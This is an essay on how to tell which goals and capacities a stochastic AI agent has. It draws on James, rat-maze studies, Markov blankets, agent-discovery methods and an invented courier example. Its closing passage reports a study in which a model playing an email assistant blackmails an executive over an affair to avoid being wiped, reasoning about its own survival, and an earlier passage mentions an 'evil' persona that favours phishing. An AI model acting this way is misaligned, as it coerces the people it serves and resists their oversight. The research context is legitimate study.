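# How to tell which goals and capacities a variable, rerouting AI system has, and how many

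## The question and the terms it needs

To individuate something is to say what makes it one thing rather than two, and what makes it the same thing on two occasions. This is easy for coins on a table but hard for the goals and capacities of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system. Such a system may reach the same end by different routes from one run to the next, find a second route when someone blocks the first, and keep working after an engineer disables one of its internal parts. An observer therefore can't identify a goal from the route alone, or a capacity from the part alone.

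A *goal* here is an outcome that organises a system's choices, though what it means to organise choices is disputed. A *capacity* is something a system can do reliably under stated conditions, whether or not it does so on a given run. For example, a chess program may have the capacity to lose on purpose but never use it. A *sub-capacity* is a capacity that contributes to a larger one, as keeping track of position contributes to finding a route.

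*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges at the outset that the field lacks a reliable method for attributing goals to AI agents. Someone observing an animal can at least start from decent guesses about its goals, such as feeding, fleeing and mating. With language models, the text-predicting networks behind most current AI agents, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. The same behaviour therefore fits many combinations of the two, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025).

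### Fixed ends and varying means

William James took up this question in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he looked for a mark that separates mental life from mere mechanism. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in his way, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely." He drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which lodge under an upturned jar of water, and a live frog, which swims back down and out under the rim. *Rerouting* means reaching the same outcome by another way after the usual way is blocked.

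James also discussed cases in which the body changes and the result stays the same. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the left foot will often wipe off the acid instead. James reports that Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not behave like this. Unloading one barrel of a shotgun does not make its trigger fire the other barrel. On the mechanical view, the stump should wave in the air, which James adds does sometimes happen. He adopted the pursuit of ends with a choice of means as his criterion of mind, but he declined to say whether Pflüger and Lewes were right about the frog.

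A system's goal can't be read directly from its movements, nor its capacities from the body parts it uses. Romeo climbs when the gate is shut, but his goal would be the same if it were open. The capacity to wipe survived the amputation of the right foot, so it wasn't simply a property of that foot. Inferring a goal from the end the system reaches is also unreliable, because a record of behaviour usually fits several ends. A man on his way round a wall may be heading for Juliet, for her balcony, or just away from his own family. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews decades of attempts to define goal-directedness by plasticity (reaching the goal by different paths and from different starting points) and persistence (staying on course despite disturbances). He concludes that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal "heavily underdetermined".

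### Policy, sampling and temperature

Chance makes the problem worse. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, usually written π(a | s). Arghal and colleagues studied a language model that moves one square at a time through a grid towards a goal square, so *s* is a location and *a* is one of four moves. If the policy in some square gives "up" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, the model will go up on about seven visits in ten. A *stochastic system* is one whose policy gives several actions a non-negligible probability, so runs that start identically can end differently.

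In a language model the chance enters at the level of the token, a word or fragment of a word. The network computes a score z for every possible next token, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That draw is *sampling*. A setting known as *temperature*, T, controls how much the draw favours the leading token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

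If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at T = 1. That probability rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature 0 should therefore give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The cause was traffic on the server. The number of requests that the hardware handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the order affects the rounding.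 These rounding differences occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. Some variation between runs therefore comes from how the model is served and shouldn't be taken as a sign of a second goal. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), outside services that the agent calls and the procedure that scores its work also add randomness.

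Small differences grow when a system acts over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software-repair tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. An agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which single pass through the tasks was used. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so on more than a third of the tasks five attempts would include both successes and failures. On those tasks, whether the agent appears to have the capacity after one attempt depends partly on luck.

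Even the number of routes depends on what counts as the same route. Across 8,000 runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences per task for the most consistent model and 4.2 for the least consistent. Exact matching treats two runs as different if one contains a single extra step. *GraphACM* (2026) tries to fix this by comparing actions only where runs pass through a shared state, because once two runs have diverged, their fifth steps may respond to different situations. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the order in which an agent uses its tools from the details it gives each tool, and two runs can match on the first but differ on the second.

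One run is a single draw from the policy, so it gives little information about the rest of the distribution. Suppose one system turns left 90% of the time and another 50%. A single left turn favours the first system by only 1.8 to 1, while ten left turns out of ten favour it by more than 350 to 1. This is why Arghal and colleagues ran their model ten times on every grid, at temperature 0.7, and estimated its policy from how often it made each move. The model reasons in writing before it moves, and the variation between runs arises in that reasoning. By the end of it, the probability the model assigns to its final move is nearly 1, so looking up that probability would not have shown the variation.

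### Which goal, and how many

Which goal a system has and how many goals it has are separate questions. Arghal and colleagues built a grid in which two equally short paths led to the goal square, and one of them contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The first question is whether the key is among the outcomes that guide the model's choices, or whether something else about that path attracts the model. A matching grid without the key helps answer this, and Arghal and colleagues concluded that the key biased the model. Even if they are right, the model could have two goals, reaching the square and collecting the key, or one goal and a bias towards keys.

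The count also depends on how finely one describes the outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Their stock example is a mouse in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Someone who answers "cheese" may be roughly right about which goal the mouse has without having settled whether cheddar and cream cheese make one goal or two. An observer may also be confident that a system's runs fall into two groups without knowing what goal the runs in either group serve.

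What makes something a goal is a separate question from how anyone can tell that it is there. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody observes the program when judging that a salmon is swimming home. Okasha replies that this confuses the two questions, since Mayr's claim could be true even if watching the fish were the only way to find out. I think at least the logic of that reply is correct. The criteria below are standards for what counts as one goal or one capacity, and a behavioural experiment can be evidence under any of them.

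### Three kinds of criteria

A *behavioural criterion* counts goals or capacities by what the system does across situations. By this criterion, the mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it chooses the best ones for getting cheese. If the cheese is moved and the mouse changes its path to match, that supports attributing the goal to it, and we don't need to look inside the mouse. The count depends on which situations we include, because two goals that would lead to the same move in all of them count as one. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a mouse that never reaches the cheese may have no interest in it or may be bad at mazes.

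A *functional criterion* counts goals and capacities by the role that a state or process plays in producing what the system does. In a thermostat, some inner state sets the target temperature, and the device turns the heating on or off according to the difference between the room's temperature and that target. The target plays the same role whether it is stored as a dial position or as a number in memory, so by this criterion a dial model and a digital model set to 20 degrees have the same goal. Okasha comes close to this view when he suggests that goal-directed processes may share an inner representation of the end state that helps to cause the process. The representation need not be conscious. He admits that it is difficult to say exactly when an inner state represents anything.

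A *mechanistic criterion* counts goals and capacities by a system's internal parts and by what happens when someone changes those parts. Most cars, for example, have two separate hydraulic brake circuits. If the line of one is cut, the car still stops, though less well. A mechanic who counts by parts will therefore find two braking mechanisms where the driver finds a single ability to brake. For neural networks, the usual tools are the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, and *ablation*, which means disabling or overwriting an internal component to see what changes. One difficulty, which Rajcic and Søgaard point out, is that a single system may contain several algorithms that all steer towards the same target. They also deny that goal-directedness is an objective property, arguing that any measure of it reflects the fit between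 a system and the observer's chosen model.

### An invented courier

The following example and its numbers are invented to make these standards easier to compare. A trained courier agent starts every run from the same place. A short route (A) and a long route (B) both lead to a depot that holds a parcel and a lamp. On some runs the courier stalls, meaning it stops before it reaches the depot. An observer records 100 runs under each of three conditions.

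| Condition (invented) | Result in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 90 use A, 6 use B, 4 stall |
| Route A blocked | 85 use B, 15 stall |
| Parcel and lamp moved to opposite arms of a fork | 70 go to the parcel, 30 to the lamp |

With both routes open, the invented courier nearly always ends up at the depot. Its choices may be organised around the depot, the parcel, the lamp, or the parcel and lamp together, since every run that reaches one reaches all of them. A habit of following A would also explain 90 of the runs. The 6 runs along B might reflect a real alternative or just be unlikely samples, and an observer who stopped after ten runs would have about a 54% chance of never seeing B.

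When A is blocked, the courier does what Romeo did and takes another route, B, in 85 runs. How strongly this is evidence of a goal depends on what else could have produced the detour, such as a trained rule of taking B whenever A is shut. The courier stalls in 15 runs, up from 4 when A was open. It may have a limited capacity to use the longer route, or its goal may have less influence on what it does when the route is long, and the totals are consistent with either explanation. They also don't show whether the process that picks B here is the same one that picked it 6 times when A was open.

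The fork separates the parcel from the lamp for the first time. A 70 to 30 split would be unlikely if the courier chose at random with equal odds. Allowing for sampling error, it probably goes to the parcel about 60% to 78% of the time. The split doesn't show whether the courier has one goal that it pursues unreliably or two that compete. It also doesn't show whether the objects matter, because a courier that favoured one arm of the fork could produce the same result. Nor does it show whether one internal process steered the courier or two, because the data cover only where the courier went.

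## Deciding where the system begins and ends

To say that a system has a goal, we have to say what the system includes. The invented courier may include more than whatever moves along the routes. Suppose its network stores no layout of its own and plans every trip from a map in a separate file, which shows the routes, any closures and a symbol for the depot. When route A is closed, the network finds route B in 85 of 100 runs with the file, but never without it. The capacity to reroute then belongs to the network and the map together, not to the network alone.

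It is harder to tell whether the goal belongs to the network or to a larger system that includes its map. If a prankster moves the depot symbol on the map to an empty yard, the courier goes to the yard. The network has succeeded if its goal is to reach the symbol, but the larger system may have had the depot as its goal and failed because its map was wrong.

### Candidates for a language-model agent

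A language-model agent has no body to suggest a boundary. One candidate is the trained model, which consists of the network's architecture and its weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights stay the same through every conversation, though developers can change them by further training. A goal that belongs to the weights should therefore show up wherever they run. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users are not talking to the model. *Where is the Mind* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports his three reasons: the model is an abstract function that could exist without ever running, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one description to fit. The third reason matters most for goals. If another prompt makes the same weights produce a villainous character, it is false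 that the weights want to help people, though training may still have made helpfulness the usual result.

A single run is more specific. Operators often send successive messages in one conversation to different servers, and one processor may handle many conversations at once, so a run can't be a piece of hardware. Chalmers holds that users interact with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, and he says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, describes his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, where the customer has only one cart even though machines around the world keep track of it.

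During a run, the system keeps the text so far and a store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the model uses to compute each new token. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the cache can carry something like an intention. Researchers asked Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". It wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and internal activity representing that word appeared before the line began. The statement "It is going to end on 'rabbit'" was true of that run but could be false of another run on the same weights.

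An operator can switch models halfway through the line. The new model receives the text but can't use the old cache, so it processes the text from the beginning and may settle on "habit" instead. On Chalmers's view, the thread survives the switch, so one agent would have changed its plan. Beckmann and Butlin think it more likely that a second agent has replaced the first.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next, and that these are too little to make a persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. That number alone isn't persuasive, because the cache contains little information that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. The model can rebuild nearly the same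 cache from the transcript. The rhyme is better evidence because an early internal state helped cause a later word.

Even one run may lack stable aims, since a user can persuade a model to adopt another character partway through. The character is therefore another candidate for the system. Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable, recognisable profile of beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. A persona can recur across conversations, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it by changing the network's internal activity along a direction called a persona vector.

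Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model likes a task. When the model played its default assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it played an "evil" persona, activity was high for phishing. So the assistant would rather not write phishing emails, but this isn't true of the evil persona, although both run on the same weights.

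The number of personas is less clear. In another experiment from the same review, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and looked for the directions along which the roles differed. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation; in another, it took 19. A small number of directions could reflect either a few distinct characters or a smooth range with no natural borders.

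Most agents also include software that gives the model instructions, tools and stored notes. The model retains nothing between calls, which *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) gives as one reason that a single lasting agent is hard to identify. Continuity comes from the text that the software feeds back in. *What Do AI Agents Talk About* (2026) examined agents on a social network for AI systems, where the software put a description of each agent's personality at the start of every prompt. The agents kept distinct voices and favourite topics from one session to the next. Someone who edits such a description can probably change what the agent pursues without changing the weights.

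However, a stored note has no effect until the model reads it. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an ingredient of an agent's identity can constrain the next action only if it is in the text the model is processing. Suppose an agent's notes include an instruction to protect privacy, but the software leaves them out of the prompt. The agent as a whole may have the goal of protecting privacy over a week but lack it during the current step. The condition seems too strict as a general rule, because training could have made the model careful with private data even without a note.

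A group of agents can also have a goal that none of its members has. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analyse a common training arrangement in which an actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the reward that follows. The actor aims for a high rating and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims for high reward. Together they steer towards it, and Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed description with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent. Such a group lasts as long as its parts keep exchanging information, and an engineer can intervene on a part or on the channel between parts. In the incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating, so a goal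 might have belonged to individual agents, to the group or to both.

### Statistical boundaries

One way to choose a boundary is to look for it in the statistics. Draw a diagram with a dot for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The *Markov blanket* of a set of variables consists of three kinds of neighbour outside the set:

- variables with an arrow into the set;
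- variables that receive an arrow from the set;
- other variables with an arrow into one of those receivers.

For anyone who knows the values in the blanket, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The free-energy principle is a theory that describes organisms and other lasting systems as minimising a measure of surprise. Its supporters use these blankets to mark the boundary between an agent and its environment. On their view, an animal's senses and actions form the blanket, separating its internal states from the world.

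For one step of the invented courier's trip, the diagram might be a chain:

terrain → survey report → map → network state → move → new position

The blanket of the network's state consists of the map and the move. Anyone who knows both learns nothing more about the network from the survey report. The map and the network together also have a blanket, which consists of the survey report and the move. Both blankets satisfy the equation. Every set of variables in such a diagram has a blanket, so we can't tell whether the map is part of the courier by finding one.

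Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that the literature conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for reasoning about a statistical model. A "Friston blanket", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They consider Pearl blankets well supported but of limited philosophical use, and think Friston blankets could settle philosophical disputes, but only given strong theoretical assumptions. The courier's chain gives two Pearl blankets. Someone who concludes from either that the map is really inside or outside the courier has added such an assumption.

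Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the uses of blankets lie on a continuum, so dividing them sharply loses something. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that Friston blankets wouldn't achieve what is claimed for them even if one accepted them. A continuum may more fairly describe how scientists use the idea, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the courier's blankets to the other.

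### What would change its policy

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

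Their smallest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

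P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kenton and colleagues start with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9. The table compares this with two changed versions of the set-up.

| Setting | Cheese after choosing right | Cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left: p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Ice usually reverses the move: p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

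Each change lasts for many trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, while everything else stays the same. A mouse that seeks the cheese switches from right to left in both changed versions. The experimenter records each switch as an arrow to the mouse's decision rule, one from the ice and one from the cheese's placement.

The experimenter needs more interventions to find out which outcome the mouse is after. The first breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The second restores that link and breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that the mouse lands on a random square whatever it chooses. If it stops adjusting its choice to where the cheese is, its earlier adjustments depended on what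 the choice could bring about. If both happen, the procedure labels the choice as a decision, the position as a chance event and getting the cheese as what the mouse values. It assigns the decision and the value to one agent because an arrow of the right kind connects them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram, but only under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option and break ties in a fixed way. A hypothetical courier that goes to the parcel in 70 runs and the lamp in 30 may not meet either condition. The experimenter could still test whether those frequencies change when the consequences do, but the proof wouldn't guarantee that the resulting diagram is correct.

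The definition also excludes some systems that people commonly call agents. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the attached thermostat will keep working as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together count as one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained network with fixed weights as an agent, but they do count the process that trained it.

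Whether the courier qualifies depends on whether the observer counts the map as part of the system. Suppose the weights are fixed, a rockfall closes route A, and a mapmaker marks the closure. If the map is outside the boundary, the courier's policy is a rule that takes a map and a location and gives a move. The closure changes the map but not the rule, so the courier fails the test. If the map is inside, the policy takes only a location. At the junction, this policy changes from A to B because taking A now has a different result, so the courier passes. But it passes only because somebody updated the map, and the reasoning about the thermostat suggests that the mapmaker may belong inside the boundary too.

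Groups pose a different problem. When Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to a human and a robot that share one objective, it assigns all their decisions to the same agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it in later work. A team of identical software agents with the same objective would pose the same problem, because their objective couldn't show where one agent ends and the next begins.

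### Choosing a frame

The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the mouse's diagram leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values. Likewise, an observer who recorded only whether the courier reached the depot could conclude that the courier's goal was to reach the depot, even though it went there for the parcel.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency as a whole. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. To check these conditions, an observer must first decide where the boundary runs, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues call these four decisions a *reference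 frame* and argue that whether a system is an agent has no answer until someone specifies that frame.

In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and observes or just another object. The boundary of a neural network can also be drawn in different places. An observer can include every layer and the generator that supplies the random numbers, or only the last few layers. This choice affects whether the system is stochastic. If the generator is inside the boundary, the courier may do different things after identical starts. If it is outside, its numbers are one more input, and the same inputs always produce the same move, apart from rounding differences.

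Deciding whether a system has a goal requires a commitment about what counts as one, because almost anything fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for every outcome fits anything a system does, since no action is then worse than any other. Abel and colleagues mention that one could prefer the frames that predict or explain the most, but they leave the choice open. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof.

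They argue convincingly that several boundaries are available, but less convincingly that the choice between them is arbitrary. Once an observer has drawn a boundary, much of what is true of the system inside it doesn't depend on the observer. The courier's network can't find route B without its map, wherever the boundary is drawn. People also usually have a reason for asking. An engineer who finds the courier waiting in an empty yard wants to know whether to correct the map or retrain the network, and so has to draw the boundary between the two.

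## Blocking a route and reading the result

Once an observer has decided what belongs to the system, one way to test for a goal is to block the system's usual route, as the wall blocked Romeo's, and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. But detours can have several causes, some unrelated to any goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this idea into a definition that applies to machines as well as animals. They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a goal in this sense, but a clock doesn't, even though someone built it for a purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any final position. Negative feedback keeps the torpedo on course. The gap between its present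 state and the final one controls its next movement, so if it drifts left of the ship, the error turns it right.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also allow for purposeful behaviour that isn't corrected along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to guide the movement by sight. If someone dropped a pane of glass between them mid-strike, the snake would presumably hit the glass, but it would still have been striking at the frog. Failure to reroute is therefore weak evidence against a goal when the system has no time or means to adjust.

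In 1953, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite made plasticity, the use of different paths to one outcome, central to his account of goal-directed behaviour. Others, including Ernest Nagel, developed the related idea of persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a persistent system as one that compensates for disturbances within a certain range. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system hadn't compensated. Closing a road the courier never uses is not a disturbance, so the courier's arrival on time that day shows no persistence.

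These definitions work best for systems that succeed. A cat that crouches at a mousehole all night and catches nothing is still after a mouse. We can't always identify that goal by asking whether the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment the mouse came out. The cat would turn to the salmon, so the conditional is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. Blocking a route can have the same effect. If training has taught a courier to abandon its delivery whenever it meets a hazard, closing the road removes the goal that the experimenter wanted to detect.

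In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama add a requirement about how behaviour ends. They say an action must start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategies, and finish in a way that makes sense for the goal. It might stop on success, continue while success is still possible, or give up coherently. They base this on a theory of how living things maintain themselves, but an experimenter can check how a machine's behaviour ends without accepting that theory.

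### The procedure

Put together, these ideas suggest a test with six steps:

1. Record the routes the system takes over many runs with nothing blocked.
2. Block the most used route and change nothing else.
3. Check that the system registers the block.
4. Record whether it reaches the same end, how often, and at what cost in time, steps or errors.
5. Remove the end, keep the block, and check that the rerouting stops.
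6. Repeat the test with detours that never occurred in training.

An observer needs a record of the usual routes to tell a detour from ordinary variation. The invented courier took route B in only 6 of 100 runs while both routes were open, so 85 runs along B after A was closed is a large change. If it had already been taking B 85 times, the same result would be almost no evidence of a detour.

Changing something else along with the route gives the system another reason to behave differently. If the workers who close A put a bright sign at the entrance to B, the courier may take B because of the sign. This problem often arises with software agents, since the error message for a blocked file may also include the name of another file.

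A system can't respond to a block it hasn't registered. If nobody marks the closure on the courier's map, the courier may drive up to the rockfall and stall on every run, which would show that the map is out of date without revealing the courier's goal. In brains, neural activity can indicate that a block has registered. Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, find that the prefrontal cortex consistently responds to detours while the hippocampus does not, and they propose that the lateral prefrontal cortex signals the mismatch between the route the animal expected and the one it finds. For a language-model agent, one can first check whether the refusal appears in the text the model processes.

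An observer who doesn't count steps will treat a courier that arrives after 40 steps the same as one that arrives after 4,000. Removing the depot tests whether the courier's detour depends on it. If the map shows that the depot is gone and the courier still turns into B whenever A is shut, then the closure is enough to produce the turn. The experimenter should allow some time for the turns to stop, because a sensible courier might check the site once before giving up. New detours are needed because a courier that met the closure of A a thousand times in training may have learned a rule specific to that closure.

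### Rats in blocked mazes

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats a maze with three paths to one food box. The second-shortest path rejoined the shortest before the box, so those two shared a final stretch, and the longest path avoided it. After the rats had used all three, the experimenters blocked the shortest path near its start, and the rats took the second-shortest. They then moved the block to the shared stretch, which closed both shorter paths. A rat that had only learned to try the paths in order of length should still have taken the second-shortest. Tolman and Honzik reported that the rats tended to take the longest, and they called this "insight".

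Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) put simulated rats through the same design in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*. The rats had 12 trials in the open maze, 156 with a block, and then the test. The long middle phase gives a habit plenty of time to form. An animal that takes the longest path at the test is going against its recent training, so a memorised response to the earlier block can't explain the choice.

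Martinet and colleagues distinguish stored routes from maps. A stored route is a chain of places and actions, kept separately from other routes, so it doesn't record which stretches it shares with them. A topological map joins the routes into one network of connected places. In the simulation, a signal spreads backwards from the goal through this network, weakening at each link, and the simulated rat moves in the direction the strongest signal comes from. When a block breaks the shared link, the signal can reach the rat only along the longest path. The simulation shows that a map and a spreading signal are enough to produce "insight" in this maze, though it doesn't establish that real rats work the same way.

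A later, more famous maze experiment has not held up well. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to follow a winding path to food, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. They then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones arranged like the rays of the sun. Of the 53 rats whose choices counted, 19 (36%) chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. If the rats had picked at random among the 12 paths included in the analysis, about 8% would have chosen that path.

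*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies of this maze, containing 47 experiments. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they showed no preference. In the original test, besides changing the route, the experimenters replaced the layout and removed the food box. They left the lamp shining near the old food site, so a rat heading for the light would have looked like a rat taking a shortcut. In two later studies, human participants based their choices largely on a visual cue.

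The scoring was lenient as well. Tolman and colleagues counted a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took 3.5 minutes on average, and every rat had explored several paths by then. If a rat first chose one of the six paths they had excluded, they counted its second choice. Duvelle and Grieves don't think any one of these features explains the original result, since some replications copied them and found no shortcutting. The 1930 maze was easier for the rats, because they already knew all three paths and only had to work out which was still open.

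### Balls, random walks and memorised detours

A ball rolling down a hill can go round a stone and still reach the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not count this as pursuing a goal, because the ball's behaviour is passive, meaning that the ball supplies none of the energy for its movement. But by the same standard they class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a bird that soars back to its nest surely has a goal.

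A better way to tell the ball from Romeo is to build a long ridge across the slope. The ball will stop behind it, as James's filings stopped at the card, because it can't move uphill first to get down later. The ball will also roll to the same place whether or not there is a bucket at the bottom. Tugby defines persistence relative to a range of disturbances, so the definition allows someone to say that the ball's goal is the lowest point and that it persists against small stones. The ball's range is very narrow, but the definition doesn't say how wide a range has to be.

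Random search can reach the same outcome by many different routes. Suppose a walker starts at the closed end of a corridor and moves one step either way on the toss of a coin, except that at the closed end it can only step forward. It will take 100 steps on average to reach a square ten steps away, while a walker heading for that square needs ten. Anyone who records only arrivals will credit both with persistence. But the random walker keeps moving when it reaches the square, and it wanders in the same way if the square contains nothing. A random walker that stops at the square is harder to classify, because the square affects where it stops but none of the steps before that.

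When a trained system reroutes, the most serious rival explanation to planning is that it memorised the alternatives. A courier could store a detour for every closure it met in training, and on those closures it would behave just like a courier that plans. New closures tend to distinguish the two, though a general rule such as "if the road is shut, take the next one on the left" might handle many of them without planning. Failure on a new closure is also ambiguous, because a system can still have the goal but be unable to find another way to it. This may have happened when a model trained on taxi rides lost its way after forced detours. Researchers can also look for replanning directly inside the network, as they have done with one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

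Whether a courier with a complete table of detours has the depot as its goal depends on the criterion. If the table covers every situation tested, the courier has the same goal as the planner by a behavioural criterion. By a functional criterion, it may have no such goal, because no state inside it stands for the depot. If the depot moved, the planner would need to change one entry on its map, while the other courier would need a new table.

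### What 85 detours are worth

With A closed, the invented courier took B in 85 of 100 runs and stalled in 15. Suppose that a courier with the depot as its goal would reroute with probability 0.9. One with a fixed habit of following A would do so with probability 0.25, because it would sometimes blunder into B after reaching the block. These probabilities are invented too. To compare the two explanations, divide the probability that each gives to every result and add up the logarithms:

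85 × ln(0.9 / 0.25) + 15 × ln(0.1 / 0.75) ≈ 108.9 − 30.2 ≈ 79 nats

A *nat* is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. One nat in favour of an explanation multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72, and equals about 1.44 bits. Each detour adds 1.28 nats for the goal, and each stall subtracts 2.01. The total of 79 nats multiplies the odds by roughly 10³⁴.

A figure that large mostly shows how badly the fixed habit predicts the data, since the habit would have led us to expect about 25 detours. A memorised rule of taking B when A is shut, if it works with probability 0.85, beats the goal by about 1.2 nats, which is negligible. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs were only 20 independent ones, each counted five times, the evidence against the habit would shrink to about 16 nats. That is still overwhelming, so the choice of explanations to compare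 is a much bigger problem than the number of runs.

The same data provide exactly 0 nats of evidence about whether the courier wants the parcel or the lamp. Both are at the depot, so the courier should reroute with the same probability whichever one it wants. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. More runs would not help, however many there were, which is the multiple-goals objection in its simplest form.

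### Blocking a sentence

When a language model reasons in writing before it acts, experimenters can also block parts of that reasoning. They delete a sentence, let the model continue from that point, and see whether it still does the same thing. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Its reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", and the researchers wanted to know whether those sentences help cause the blackmail.

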